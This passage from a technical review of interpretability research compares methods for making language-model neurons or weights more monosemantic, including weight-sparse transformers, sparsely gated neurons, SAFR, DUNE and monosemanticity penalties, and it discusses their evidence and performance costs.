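A case study on state capitals suggests that some small groups of neurons have understandable roles. For a question about Dallas, researchers sorted 23 neurons into six groups by their automatically generated descriptions, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the description. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different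 state. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

However, faithfulness and completeness don't measure how many features a neuron represents. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural subjects and base64 text. The verb task contains no base64, so the neuron would act like a simple plural detector and could belong to a small, faithful circuit. Each task in the study used sentences built from a fixed pattern, so a neuron's other features would be unlikely to appear.

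A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. On the verb task, a circuit built by selecting connections instead of neurons needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Gating in Llama's neurons is a further difficulty. Each neuron multiplies Swish(g) by u, where g and u are different linear functions of the layer's input. Swish(g) is g · sigmoid(g), so it has the same sign as g. Both g and u can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows the strongest examples for each combination separately.

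One example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. The neuron's output weights are closely linked to the word "again". When g and u were both negative, its strongest activations often came just before a place where "again" would fit, such as after "once". When g was positive and u negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The other two sign combinations showed no obvious pattern.

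This neuron is only one example, and Gerstner and Schütze didn't compare neurons with SAE features. Still, the neuron shows that the usual test can also miss a clear meaning. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so activations with a negative g tend to be small. The "again" examples were much weaker than the neuron's strongest activations, so a researcher who looked only at those would have missed them.

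## What stronger sparsity constraints achieve, and what they cost

SoLU makes activations only approximately sparse, and weight decay never makes a weight exactly zero. Researchers have since imposed much stricter sparsity. In 2025, a team at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. Parts of these models are simple enough to follow weight by weight. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their neurons are still polysemantic.

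### Forcing weights to be exactly zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The fraction kept was the same for every matrix and fell gradually from 100%, usually over the first half of training.

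The optimiser still computes gradients for every weight, including those set to zero, so a later step can move a zeroed weight far enough to put it among the largest in its matrix.

Training also used weight decay at the usual setting of 0.1, but this works very differently from a limit on the number of nonzero weights. An L2 penalty is the same for two neurons with input weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) as for the rotated pair, (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). But the original pair has two nonzero weights and the rotated pair has four, so a limit of two in total allows only the original.

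The limit also applies to the weights that connect neurons to the residual stream. The residual stream's coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, therefore gain a special role they lack in an ordinary transformer. Most of the models had 2,048 channels, so if 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, a neuron takes input from about 20 channels on average.

The researchers replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm to make zeros meaningful in the residual stream. RMSNorm rescales a vector without subtracting its mean, so it keeps the zeros in (4, 0, 0, 0) at zero, whereas LayerNorm would turn them into −0.58.

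The limit on activations was milder. At several points in each layer, including just after the GeLU, the model kept the quarter of the values furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. This improved the tradeoff between performance and interpretability, but making activations much sparser worsened it.

### Finding and measuring circuits

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

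For each task, an automated search looked for the smallest circuit that performs well. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons or attention channels, and the nonzero weights that connect them. The search gave each node a number that determined whether the node stayed or was fixed at its average activation, then adjusted these numbers to reduce the task loss and the number of nodes. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

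Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on Python code. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the model depends on these nodes.

The size comparison somewhat favours sparse models, because the researchers measured a circuit mainly by its number of connections. If 20 channels feed 10 neurons in a dense model, the circuit has 200 connections, even if most of the weights are tiny. A circuit with the same 30 nodes in a sparse model might have only a few. So a circuit with 16 times fewer connections doesn't necessarily have 16 times fewer neurons.

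Still, fewer connections make a circuit easier to follow. The string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse model has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to check by hand. Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections for their verb task in Llama, though the tasks and models are very different.

### Two circuits explained

The string-closing circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

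Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head detects a nested list when that average is high enough.

Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They also got the sparse model to mistake a simple list for a nested one by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

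Correctly predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence than finding a theme in a neuron's top examples. However, the researchers chose circuits that seemed simple, and explaining each one by hand took about a day.

### Neurons that are still polysemantic

A small circuit shows that a task uses few parts of the model, but those parts may also do other things, so Gao and colleagues checked how nodes from the string-closing circuit behaved on ordinary training data. Some, but not all, were monosemantic there too. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models.

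Weight sparsity can't prevent a neuron from responding to two unrelated features, because that takes only two input weights if each feature has its own channel. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be better for the model than none. They also suggest that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of neurons per layer, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

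Some results support the second explanation, that neurons share features partly because there are too few neurons. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also gave smaller circuits, but made its predictions worse.

The circuits may also leave out some of what the model does. The search fixes the nodes outside a circuit at their averages. A stricter test would set them to values they take on other text and check that the circuit still works. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments and acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by that standard. A 2026 post by Drori raises the same concern in its title, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

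### Why exact zeros are expensive

SoLU without the LayerNorm would have required a model up to about twice as large. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

A model with few nonzero weights should in principle need less computation, but graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't fill these blocks, so the fast units spend most of their work multiplying zeros. Training also needs full-sized gradients to decide which weights to keep, and leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

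Gao and colleagues believe that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, though better software could narrow the gap. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They conclude that the method won't produce interpretable versions of the most capable models.

Instead, they suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with extra layers that translated between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

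### Testing individual weights

Gao and colleagues mostly studied parts of the model that mattered for a chosen task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tried to explain when each one matters across all kinds of text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model read these cases and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only on tokens that fit the rule, and then only on tokens that didn't:

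recovery = (L_removed − L_fits) / (L_removed − L_full)

inverse = (L_removed − L_others) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model, and L_removed is the loss without the weight. L_fits is the loss with the weight restored only on tokens where the rule applies, and L_others is the loss with it restored only on the other tokens. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on the other tokens lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, its inverse was at most 0.25, and it applied to at most half of all tokens.

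The table shows the percentage of weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Training text | Same text used to write the rule | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | Simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
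| Pythia-70M, dense | Varied text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results. Its conclusion says the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have an explanation, but that includes all the parameters that are zero. Most of the weights that have an effect had no rule that passed reliably.

Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. But the test may still be harder for the dense model to pass. A dense model spreads its computation over far more weights, so removing one usually changes the loss very little, and such small changes are hard to measure reliably. The dense models had few weights with a large effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect had a reliable rule.

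Most of the rules just list a few tokens. The test can't detect a weight that depends on the meaning of a passage, so the true share of interpretable weights may be higher. But a rule explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

It can also be hard to say how many features a neuron has. For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules for some of these weights describe numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. One could say the neuron represents numbers, or that it combines several narrower features.

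### Choosing a few neurons for each token

Schug's layers, which select a small number of neurons from a very large pool, require less compute. Most of the weights are nonzero, but the model uses only a few of them on each token. In the main models, each layer has 16 parallel channels that select eight neurons each, so 128 neurons are active at a time.

Schug compared these models with several alternatives, including ordinary GeLU layers, gated layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which divide the neurons into groups and use only some groups for each token. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and were trained at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Schug reports that the new design improved perplexity across the budgets.

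He had tuned the training settings on a gated model, so they shouldn't have favoured the new design. But the comparison is based on arithmetic operations, not time. Current processors run large blocks of dense computation more efficiently, so the same number of operations may take different amounts of time. The compute budgets were also small, and the advantage might change at larger ones.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug recorded which neurons the model chose for each token and how strongly it weighted them, then looked for other tokens with similar choices. The closest matches for the name "Max" were mostly other names, and those for "dog" included other animals. For "wore", even the closest matches were quite different and had no obvious connection in meaning.

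Schug also tested whether the selection of neurons affects the model's answers. Given "The turtle was", the model should continue with "slow". He replaced the selection for this noun with the selection for a different noun, and measured how far the answer moved towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and stronger when he made the change at the noun than at the last word.

These experiments examine combinations of neurons, so they don't show whether individual neurons are monosemantic. A feature could still be spread over several of the 128 active neurons, and a neuron could belong to many unrelated combinations. But Schug cites a 2026 study by Herbst and colleagues that found neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to become less polysemantic as the models use a smaller share of their experts.

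### Penalising overlap with SAFR

Other researchers have tried to reduce polysemanticity without forcing anything to zero. *SAFR* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) adds two penalties to the training loss of a one-layer transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One discourages the vectors for important words from overlapping with those for other words, and the other encourages overlap between the vectors for words that attention links closely.

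The measure of interpretability is the drop in accuracy after removing the 30% of words to which the model gives the most distinct vectors. Accuracy dropped 18 percentage points on short reviews and 27 on long ones. With an ordinary transformer, it rose 3 points on short reviews and dropped 4 on long ones. About half of the improvement came from an extra layer that identifies important words, and this layer had a similar effect without the penalties.

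This measure shows that the model gives distinct vectors to words that matter for its answer. It provides little evidence about neurons, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their overlap. The same overlap could therefore occur with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons.

With SAFR, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.0% on the short reviews but fell from 80.9% to 78.2% on the long ones, although Chang and colleagues say that SAFR doesn't compromise performance.

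### Splitting neurons after training with DUNE

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's polysemantic units into parts without changing the model's behaviour. It collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and works out how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. If pictures of dogs and pictures of oceans activate the unit through different units in that layer, the method puts them into separate groups. It then creates a subunit for each group and divides the unit's original weights among the subunits.

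For example, suppose a unit has a weight of 2 from a dog detector, 3 from an ocean detector and 1 from a detector that responds to both kinds of picture. DUNE could split it like this:

(2, 3, 1) = (2, 0, 0.5) + (0, 3, 0.5)

The two subunits always sum to the original unit's value before any activation function, so the rest of the model receives the same signal.

The main test used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta. Splitting raised the similarity score for each unit's top examples from 36 to 65, while the best alternative, a type of SAE, reached 57. A broader test measured how well a single concept predicted each unit's activity across the whole range of activations. That score rose from 10.5 to 34.1, only slightly above the best SAE's 33.0. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, while replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions reduced it by up to about 7 points.

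The 768 units in this test were the outputs of a layer with 3,072 inputs, so they seem to correspond to coordinates of an MLP layer's output, not to its hidden neurons.

DUNE's subunits are also not sparse. In the example, a picture of a dog activates the dog detector and the shared detector at strength 1, but the ocean subunit still has a value of 0.5. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that such activity may make the subunits harder to interpret. Units can still become more coherent without becoming sparser, and sparse neurons can remain polysemantic.

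DUNE doesn't reduce the model's performance because the model can still use superposition, and its later layers still receive the original mixed signal. It is an alternative to SAEs for studying a trained model, but it doesn't show that a model could be trained to have monosemantic neurons without losing performance.

### Does monosemanticity harm performance?

Researchers in this area mostly assume that monosemantic neurons are desirable, and study how much they reduce performance. Some have instead tried to improve models by making them less monosemantic.

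Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, start from the observation that monosemantic neurons seem less common and less important in larger models. They suggest that losing these neurons may partly explain why larger models perform better. But larger models differ in many other ways, and each neuron should matter less when a model has more of them.

To test the idea, they gave each activation z a monosemanticity score:

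score = (z − average)² / variance

The average and variance come from the same neuron's activations on other inputs. A penalty in two middle layers then pulled the 2% of activations with the highest scores back towards their averages. It applied to the output of each transformer block, so it acted on the residual stream and not directly on MLP neurons.

The score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many features cause it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its score when active is 99, whether that 1% consists of one feature or ten unrelated features. A neuron that responds to one feature, present on 20% of tokens, scores only 4. Wang and colleagues checked that neurons already identified as monosemantic score highly when their features appear, but this doesn't show that polysemantic neurons always score low.

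They trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using a tenth of the usual number of training steps. The table shows how many questions the largest model answered correctly on the standard test sets without being given examples. These counts correspond to the published percentages.

| Test | Questions | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 264 | 270 |
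| PIQA | 1,838 | 1,244 | 1,249 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 791 | 815 |

Most of the gain comes from SciQ, where ordinary dropout got almost the same result, with 813 correct answers. When the model saw five examples before each question, the penalty slightly lowered its score on PIQA. The smaller models also improved on average, but these differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

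Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) had already argued the opposite, that monosemanticity should be encouraged, in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, a response to earlier work by Wang's group. They found that the benefit of inhibiting monosemantic neurons didn't hold for other models. In preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer, a penalty on correlated features made activations sparser and improved results.

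Neurons can also be uncorrelated without being monosemantic. Suppose features A and B are independent and have equal variance. If one neuron computes A + B and another computes A − B, the neurons are uncorrelated, but each responds to both features.

One group penalised unusually strong activations while a model was learning to predict text, and the other penalised correlations during a later stage of training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither group measured how many features each neuron represents, so their results don't show whether monosemanticity itself helps or harms a model. The cross-entropy argument from Bricken and colleagues is a better reason to expect harm, at least when neurons are scarce.

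### The methods compared

The table includes SoLU for comparison. Only the weight-sparse models force most weights to be exactly zero.

| Method | What it makes sparse | Interpretability measure | Performance cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Activations, approximately | Neurons that people can explain quickly | Little or none | About 50 billion parameters |
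| Weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues | Weights, and activations more mildly | Size of circuits; Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested single weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for similar ability | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Sparsely gated linear neurons, Schug | Neurons used on each token | Similarity between combinations of neurons, and their effect on answers | None found at equal computation | 4 billion parameters for perplexity, four layers for interpretability |
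| SAFR, Chang and colleagues | Nothing directly; it changes the overlap between word vectors | Accuracy lost when important words are removed | Accuracy up 1.2 points on one task and down 2.7 on the other | One layer |
| DUNE, Bağcı and colleagues | Nothing; it splits existing units | Similarity of top examples, and how well one concept predicts activity | No loss of accuracy, but more units to compute | DINOv2-B in the main comparison |
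| Inhibiting monosemantic neurons, Wang and colleagues | Nothing; it penalises unusual activations | How far an activation is from its average | Small gains on most tests | 2.8 billion parameters |
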